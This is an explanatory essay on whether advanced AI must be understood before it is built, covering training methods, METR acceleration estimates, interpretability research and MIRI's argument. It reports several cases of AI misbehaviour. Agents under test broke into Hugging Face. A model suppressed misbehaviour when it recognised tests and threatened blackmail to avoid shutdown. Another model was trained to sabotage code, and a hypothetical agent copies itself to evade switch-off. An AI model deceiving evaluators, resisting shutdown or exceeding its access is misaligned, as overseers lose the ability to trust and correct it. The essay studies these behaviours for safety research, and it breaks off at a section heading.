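# How well must advanced AI systems be understood before they are built?

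## What is the disagreement about?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Their engineers can measure much of what today's systems do, but they cannot fully explain it or reliably predict how a new system will act in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers disagree about how much better this understanding must become before anyone builds a system more capable than people. Some think a science of how such systems behave must come first, while others think that science can only develop through building, testing and releasing successively stronger systems.

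The dispute centres on superintelligence, the usual name for an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines the term slightly more broadly to cover all human capacities, including economic and military ones. MIRI is a nonprofit that argues against building such a system with present methods. The most capable general AI models that exist at a given time are called frontier models. In late November 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

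### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, these numbers are random and the network's output is noise.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, split into words and pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. After "The capital of France is", an untrained network gives almost the same probability to every piece in its vocabulary. An optimisation program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have made that piece more likely, and makes those changes. It then repeats this on more text. A network that predicts text well has picked up grammar, many facts and some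 ability to reason, although nobody entered any of these by hand.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or solving a mathematical problem, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, a program that runs the repaired code, or another AI model. The optimisation program then adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Developers use this stage to train models that reason at length before they answer or act. The reasoning that such a model writes out is called its chain of thought, and reading it is one of the few ways to see how the model reaches a decision.

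Developers choose the data, the objective and the amount of computing power, but they do not write the network's behaviour. The programmer of a tax calculator can point to the line of code that applies a given rate, whereas a network has only parameters that mean little one at a time. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", a phrase now common in the field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes his company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems improve. His account carries some weight because it does not help his employer commercially. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network and how that produces its behaviour. Pachocki compares it to neuroscience, in which researchers identify small mechanisms but cannot describe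 how the whole works in a way they fully understand.

An aligned AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching. A system can be capable without being aligned, even in ordinary use. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's verdict, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

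Pachocki describes two ways in which developers train for alignment. In the first, a grader (usually an AI model) scores the model's conduct during reinforcement learning against a written statement of how it should behave. This works well on average but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. In the second, developers select or emphasise training text so that the model takes on a well-behaved character from the start. Later training on very hard objectives can weaken that character, until the model's reasoning still sounds good but is distorted to fit the goal. Both methods shape the model's internal structure only indirectly. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), this is true of most modern alignment techniques, because they work by shaping the training data.

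Whether such training holds up depends on generalisation, which is how learned behaviour carries over to situations that were not in training. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests from people in a chat window may not refuse the same requests when another AI system passes them on in the middle of a week-long automated project. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of it and seems unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The lack of a theory matters most for a superintelligence, which would spend much of its time on problems that neither humans nor its training data had covered.

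### Building, testing, using and releasing

The word "build" can refer to several separate steps, and a rule could apply to any of them. Training creates the model. Testing means running it under conditions researchers hope to control and recording what it can and will do. Internal use means the company's own staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for the next one. Release gives people outside the company access.

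OpenAI made most of these distinctions as early as 2023, in a statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It favoured independent audits before developers release new systems. It said that independent review before training and limits on how fast developers increase the computing power used to build new models might also become important at some point. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release or withdraw one from use.

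If developers only have to understand a system before deploying it, they can train whatever they like and study the result. Requiring them to understand it before building it is far stricter, because before training there is no model to examine. Any evidence about its behaviour has to come from weaker models, from theory or from the plan for the training run, so developers need some way to predict how the system will behave before they train it.

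The weaker demand also has a gap, because models can be used or cause harm before they are released. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring how far AI had sped up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR traced the speed-up to models that Anthropic had never released. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered them, though staff were already using such models to develop their successors. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

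### The two views and the ground between them

The understanding-first view holds that nobody should build superintelligence without adequate scientific understanding. MIRI argues that machine ability does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that today's methods would very likely give it the wrong ones, and that such a powerful system with the wrong goals would be lethal. It therefore expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding. MIRI also doubts that AI would stay at roughly human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general ability moved in a similar way, developers would have few intermediate systems to learn from, and the first serious failure of a superintelligence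 could leave people unable to correct the system or reverse its effects. The view applies to superintelligence and does not require a halt to every kind of AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, likewise asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

The iterative view holds that the needed understanding comes from building and using successively stronger systems. OpenAI argued in 2023 that planning in a vacuum is hard, because what looks right in theory often turns out differently in practice and most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It said that releasing weaker versions first lets a developer find problems while the stakes are still low, leaves fewer situations with only one chance to get things right, and gives governments and the public time to adjust. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come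 from working with its most capable models. Pachocki gives two examples of methods that, on this view, researchers would not have had if they had stopped to wait for a theory. Training on human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and checking a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble became possible only once there were models that reasoned in writing.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and MIRI could have said the same. They disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to systems more capable than people, and whether people will survive the mistakes that teach those lessons. The disagreement is also harder to pin down because "understanding" has several meanings, and a person can demand one kind of understanding but not another.

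Many researchers take an intermediate position, most commonly that requirements should rise with capability. On this view a developer may continue, but past certain levels of ability it must show stronger safeguards or better evidence. OpenAI promised to grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and said it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. By September 2026 Pachocki wanted widely mandated safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, went further in November and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much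 better state. When such a pause would end depends on what researchers learn, which brings it close to the understanding-first view.

Rules that get stricter at each level work only if people can tell when a system has reached the next one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

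### What the systems can do at the end of 2026

The time available to study AI systems depends on the pace of progress, which AI itself now affects. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, people will have less time to study each generation. This would be a problem for both camps, because it would leave less time to develop a theory and make the transition less gradual, and the iterative view relies on a gradual transition. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

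The most discussed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and it was confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. The Indian Express also reports that staff with access to the best internal model felt about twelve times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and even if output did rise twelvefold, progress did not, because the models were improving at only about twice their earlier rate. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),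 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the published version "missing too much". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's view of the cause, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the matter.

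In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its second *Research acceleration* post, on 18 November, reported that agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds OpenAI's caveat that researchers may simply have changed which tasks they hand over. Ideas still came mostly from people. The pretraining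 researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a human. For its successor in November, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

A third set of figures comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR first found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019; for recent models the doubling time is nearer four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models lag on tasks that require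 judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

Naam argues that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real work. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early-2026 model, had a horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate. Using the companies' internal data, Naam estimates that the length of real research task AI completes 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear assignments and faulty tools. His sixteen minutes is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, since a model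 that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks can still fail more than 20% of its half-hour ones. Part of the gap between Naam's estimates and METR's chart arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would cut Mythos Preview's four hours to 24 minutes, not far above the sixteen at OpenAI. However, Naam's own comparison uses longer horizons, which he extrapolates from models' scores on a general capability index. These are 33 times the task length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google, so the same adjustment would still leave a gap of three to four times.

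## What would it mean to understand an AI system?

Some people who call for a better understanding of AI systems want reliable forecasts of what a system will do, and some want an explanation of its inner workings. Others want a general theory of training, or a clear definition of the behaviour they hope to get. These kinds of knowledge differ most in what a developer can conclude from them about a system's behaviour in untested conditions.

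### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run its computer systems and needs to know whether the agent will always let staff switch it off.

A company developing an AI agent could start by predicting its behaviour in conditions like those already tested. If staff tell the agent to stop in several thousand simulated offices and it stops every time, they can estimate how often it would fail to stop in similar offices. But they can't extend that estimate to an office where, say, the agent has found a way to copy itself to another machine, because they don't know why it stopped in the others.

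One way to understand an AI system is to explain the mechanism behind its behaviour. If an agent stops when told to, researchers could try to trace the internal steps that lead from the instruction to the stop. The agent might stop because the instruction came from someone with authority over it, or because it had recognised a test. Two agents that differed in this way could pass the same tests and then behave differently in real use. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out what the agent would do in a new situation, provided the same mechanism operates there and nothing else in the network overrides it. The explanation applies only to that model, and further training can make it out of date.

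A theory of training would explain why a given process produces agents that stop for one reason and not the other. It could apply to a model that does not exist yet, so it comes closest to what people want when they demand understanding before training. How well it would predict behaviour in untested conditions depends on its detail. A theory might predict how models trained in a certain way behave on average but miss the rare situation in which one does something disastrous. Pachocki means a theory of this kind when he says that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation.

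The company also needs a precise definition of the property it wants. "Lets staff switch it off" does not settle whether an agent passes if it stops on request after starting a copy of itself elsewhere. A definition of honesty must likewise cover a model that says nothing false but leaves out a fact that would have changed the user's decision. Without a definition that settles such cases, a developer cannot say which behaviour in a new situation would count as a failure, and nobody can prove that a model has the property. The definition does not, however, predict what any model will do.

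### A chip with known workings

People can easily overestimate how much an explanation of a mechanism explains, because they usually have no right answer to compare it with. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of brain research to a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of every wire and all 3,510 transistors (the switches that do the computing). The simulation was accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which the study treated as the chip's "behaviours".

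Computer science students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as the one that adds two numbers. Engineers can explain the adding circuit in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead towards this description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation such as addition, so none is dedicated to a particular game, though a similar result in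 a brain study might have suggested a region for Donkey Kong.

Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which areas influence which got some connections right and others wrong. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, for example, the test missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, on the other registers. A method that condenses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns did better. It recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory, but these do not explain how the processor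 computes.

Jonas and Kording had complete data on a microprocessor and could alter any part of it, yet their analysis fell well short of what an engineering student knows about such a chip. AI developers have the same access, since they can record and change every number in a network. The study suggests that this access is not enough for understanding, and that a finding can be true and repeatable without explaining much.

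"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is weaker evidence about how far AI researchers will get. Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the chip in a simple way, and only while video games were starting up on it. They thought disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can often choose inputs that do roughly this. The paper's main recommendation was to test methods first on complex artificial systems whose workings are known. AI researchers now do something similar when they plant a flaw in a model and check whether a method can detect it.

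### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter check on an explanation is to see what it allows someone to prove. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the procedures a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such explanations to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. If M is the model, t an input, l the right answer and f a score of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, they look for a number b such that

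E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E is the average over all possible inputs. One way to get b is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes enormous computation. At the other extreme, anyone can prove without any work that accuracy is at least zero. Understanding should help with the proofs in between, because someone who knows how the model works does not have to check every case.

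Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained each one, from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models had a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each item in the input receives. When the researchers analyzed one model, they found that the head gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the number with the most weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 35, 40 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as 35, and the model outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the head's weighting that depends on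 position, average accuracy changed by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that relied on this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four, with averages over all 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right.

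| Proof | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It uses the mathematical fact that if this kind of network is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values, it is also right on the original input. The third proof avoids checking most of those simpler inputs by using what the researchers knew about the attention head.

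The refinement that separates the last two rows shows how understanding a model can improve a proof about it. To guarantee a result, Gross and colleagues need the lowest possible value of sums such as f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f and g now stand for contributions from two parts of the network and x, y and z for numbers in the input. A quick method is to find the lowest value of each part separately and add the two. But the lowest f may need y to be 3 and the lowest g may need y to be 50, and no input has both, so the result is too pessimistic. From taking the model apart, the researchers knew that some contributions barely depend on one of their variables. If g barely depends on z, they can average g over z for each y and add that average to f before finding the minimum, so that the same y is used for both. What remains of g is small, so minimizing it separately makes the result only slightly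 too pessimistic. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Better understanding therefore allowed a shorter proof or, at the same length, a stronger guarantee. But across the 102 kinds of proof, shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees, because the explanations behind them left out some of what the models do. Some proofs simplified the attention head to a single pattern in which bigger numbers get more weight. Among these, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the pattern more closely, although in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the guarantees. The gap between the actual 99.92% and the guaranteed 70.2% is thus a rough measure of what the explanation misses.

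*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way of grading explanations, whatever method produced them. Applying this to a frontier model would be extremely hard, and the main obstacle appeared even in these tiny networks. Any explanation leaves a remainder that looks like noise. In practice the noise in one part of a network mostly doesn't reinforce the noise in the next, but unless someone can explain why, a proof has to allow for the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the attention head's components separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became worthless. A large model has many more components where this can happen. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up.

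Proving that an AI system has a property also requires a precise account of that property. Unlike "outputs the largest number," "does not deceive its users" has no exact definition or finite list of inputs, so even a perfect account of the mechanism would not be enough to prove it.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded this work, does not expect proofs to be possible for complex models. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a network that predicts physical events and has learned that objects persist, so that a diamond in a room now will probably be there a moment later. The Center thinks researchers should be able to explain how the network's parameters produce this behavior, but only in a weaker sense than proving it. The explanation would rest on reasonable assumptions that new evidence could overturn, such as that two sources of noise are unrelated.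 Gross and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation. It might make the method usable on larger models, but it would lose the guarantee about worst cases, which is the main reason to want a proof.

### Testing the developer as well as the model

If developers must understand an AI system before building it, someone has to check that they do. In 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that evaluators check this directly. In addition to observing how a model behaves, they would assess how well its developer can explain what sort of model the training produced and why.

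Hubinger's reason was that behaviour is better evidence of ability than of alignment. A model that hides an ability will usually reveal it if developers train it on the relevant task, because training rewards success. A model that only pretends to be aligned already scores well, so training does not push it to reveal the pretence. Testers would have to detect deception by a capable system that was trying to hide it, which he thought might be harder than training an honest system. In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he still thought that observing behaviour would probably be enough to judge capabilities, but that judging alignment would probably require testing how well developers understand the model.

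He also feared that if regulators and companies defined safety as passing behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to look for deception that those tests miss. He still wanted to use behavioural tests, but to combine them with a demonstration of understanding, which would have to be better for a more capable model.

Hubinger set two main conditions for a test of how well developers understand their models. It should not prescribe a method, because the best methods will change and companies will accept a standard more readily if it leaves them a choice, and it should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. He later added that the test should concern worst-case behaviour, since a developer could understand how a model behaves on average on a narrow set of inputs and still know nothing about rare catastrophic failures.

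He did not claim to have a test that met these conditions, and he found problems with the candidates he considered. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activity in the parts of a network that are irrelevant according to an explanation, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. But an explanation in which every part is relevant would pass, because researchers would have nothing to replace. In auditing games, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, which measures the quality of the second team's tools more than its understanding of any particular model. Developers could also predict how their model will behave in new situations, but they might do this without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching it. They also can't test the model in every situation that matters. For example, it could behave well until it saw the solution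 to a code that nobody can yet break, which testers would be unable to show it.

Hubinger suggested two other tests in the discussion that followed. In the first, a developer would show that it can correct an unwanted behaviour purely by removing training data, which would demonstrate that it knows what the model learned from which data. One reader objected that this would mean retraining a near-frontier model from scratch, which hardly any institution could afford. Hubinger agreed that it was too expensive to do literally, and was not sure it would be necessary or sufficient. The second test would require companies to explain each failure after it happened. This would set a high standard, but it only works while failures are recoverable.

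Other replies questioned whether any test of understanding could work. One reader warned that developers would learn to satisfy the test without becoming any safer. Another thought that formalising understanding would require formalising how scientists choose between theories, and objected to the word "prove" because experiments can only refute a theory. A third pointed out that theories also fail outside the conditions in which scientists tested them, particularly in fields that study complex systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was experimenting with a practical fix for causal scrubbing, a version that penalises larger explanations so that the explanation "every part matters" would score badly.

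Compact proofs deal with the same loophole, because an explanation that treats everything in a network as relevant gives a proof that takes as much computation to check as running the model on every input. Compact proofs also address the worst case among the inputs they cover, and they can be based on explanations from any source. So they come closer to meeting Hubinger's conditions than the candidates he rejected, but so far only for models that find the largest of a few numbers.

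### What interpretability can explain now

Explanations of large models are much looser. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's progress up to 2025. Single neurons in a language model mostly respond to several unrelated concepts, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. A method called the sparse autoencoder partly separates these concepts into "features", combinations of neurons that each correspond to something people can recognise. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the 30 million at most about 3% of the total.

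By 2025 Anthropic's researchers could also trace some circuits, the routes by which features activate one another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, and that led to Austin. They also used circuit tracing to find that a model writing poetry picks its rhyme in advance. These findings explain the mechanism behind the model's output, including steps that never appear in its text. However, the researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

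He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, it could diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as a brain scan does in a patient. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he did not want governments to mandate interpretability tests at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require.

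Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less hopeful about complete explanations. Rob Wiblin, introducing his July 2025 interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, described a more modest aim of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now judge its work by whether it solved specific safety problems on current models.

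The team gave several reasons. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activity only approximately, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, so researchers can't tell from the experiment what the component did. Models now also reason at length and use software tools, which makes the process to be explained much more complicated. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores on technical measures without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, detectors built from their features mostly did not perform better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, contrary to one of the team's main predictions.

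Google DeepMind argues that partial understanding can be enough, and takes as evidence a case from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Partial understanding was enough here to expose a misleading test result. But the correction was only partial, so the model may behave badly at a different rate when it does not suspect a test. The researchers also did not learn why the model misbehaved in those cases, which they would need to know to predict others.

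One critic of the change, replying to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, wrote that much of AI safety research no longer even aspires to solve the problem, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by working backwards from their uses. Another reader answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A third, a long-standing sceptic, thought the failure of full reverse-engineering had been entirely foreseeable.

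In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argues for persisting with ambitious interpretability. Future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, so safety methods will have to work in untested conditions. He argues that a developer who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes might break it than one who knows only that it has worked so far. He compares the second developer to someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until it runs.

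Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. In 2022 researchers explained how a language model performs a simple grammatical task, identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Their explanation involved more than 1,500 channels across more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers worked on an existing one. His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018. He also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest measures, so researchers use weaker measures.

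One reply to Gao argued that full understanding is impossible in principle, because answering even a single question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gross and colleagues met much the same obstacle with noise. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

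### Anthropic's "global workspace"

The most striking recent result on large models came in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic's researchers, introduced a way to read concepts that are active in a model but absent from its text. A language model processes each piece of text through a series of layers. At a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the model's internal state would affect what it says, immediately or later on, and average this over a thousand texts. In symbols, if h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, they compute

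J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where t′ is the same position or any later one and "final" denotes the last layer. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for each word in the vocabulary gives a ranked list of the words that this state makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts matters, because it picks out concepts that the model could put into words in general and not only those it is about to use.

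The lists often contain intermediate steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears on the list partway through, though neither the question nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test they swapped "France" for "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

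These experiments are stronger than most of those on the microprocessor, because the explanation correctly predicts exactly how the answer will change. The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The researchers compare the patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses to share information among its specialised parts.

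Researchers have already used the method to find things that behaviour alone would not have revealed. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" were on its lists before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar concepts, it sometimes threatened blackmail. In a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared on the lists even during ordinary requests. This second case is the kind of check Jonas and Kording recommended, because the researchers already knew what there was to find.

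It is harder to say how much this contributes to Amodei's 2027 goal. These individual successes do not establish what share of problems the method would catch. According to Anthropic, the patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version of the method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Finding no alarming words is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though finding one is a good reason to investigate.

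### Is a theory of training emerging?

The last two sections concern models that already exist. To understand a model that has not been built, a developer would need a theory of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is coming. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. They point out that researchers know the equations for this process and can measure every quantity in it. In their view the difficulty is complexity, and physicists have dealt with complex systems by describing their overall behaviour without following every particle. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics".

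The evidence is of five kinds. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become easier to analyse in extreme cases, such as when their layers are infinitely wide. Simple laws describe some overall results. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers increasingly understand the settings that developers choose before training, and can find good values on a small model and use them on a large one. Different networks trained on different tasks often develop similar internal features, which suggests that there are general principles to discover.

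Simon and colleagues write that understanding "remains primitive", that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They hope the theory will eventually give AI safety a rigorous foundation, partly by supporting interpretability. They liken interpretability to biology and their own subject to physics.

Even a mature version of this theory might not meet the requirements of the understanding-first view. The research aims to predict average behaviour accurately, mostly without strict bounds on the worst case, whereas Hubinger wanted a test of understanding to concern the worst case above all. A developer might use such a theory to forecast a planned model's error rate quite precisely and still not know whether the model would deceive its users in some rare situation.

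## Why might understanding have to come first?

For most technologies, it is enough to know how a product behaves on average and to fix the rare failures as they occur. People who hold the understanding-first view think superintelligence is an exception, because one rare failure could be final. Their argument has developed over more than twenty years and in several works, and it can be set out in four premises:

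1. A sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals could cause an irreversible failure, after which people can no longer correct the system or its effects.
2. The first system able to do this will act in conditions that no earlier test reproduced.
3. Present training methods give no assurance about how a system will behave in such conditions.
4. Only a theory that holds in both the tested and the untested conditions could give that assurance.

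Therefore nobody should build such a system without such a theory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the first premise in 2003. Most of the case for the second and third comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of difficulties by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's *The Problem* restates these premises and adds the fourth. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

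Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for "assurance". He writes that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not ask for a proof or for a system that shares human values exactly. He thinks present methods cannot meet even this standard. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, that developers should not take an irreversible risk of this size without assurance. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject that judgement.

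### Could a failure be irreversible?

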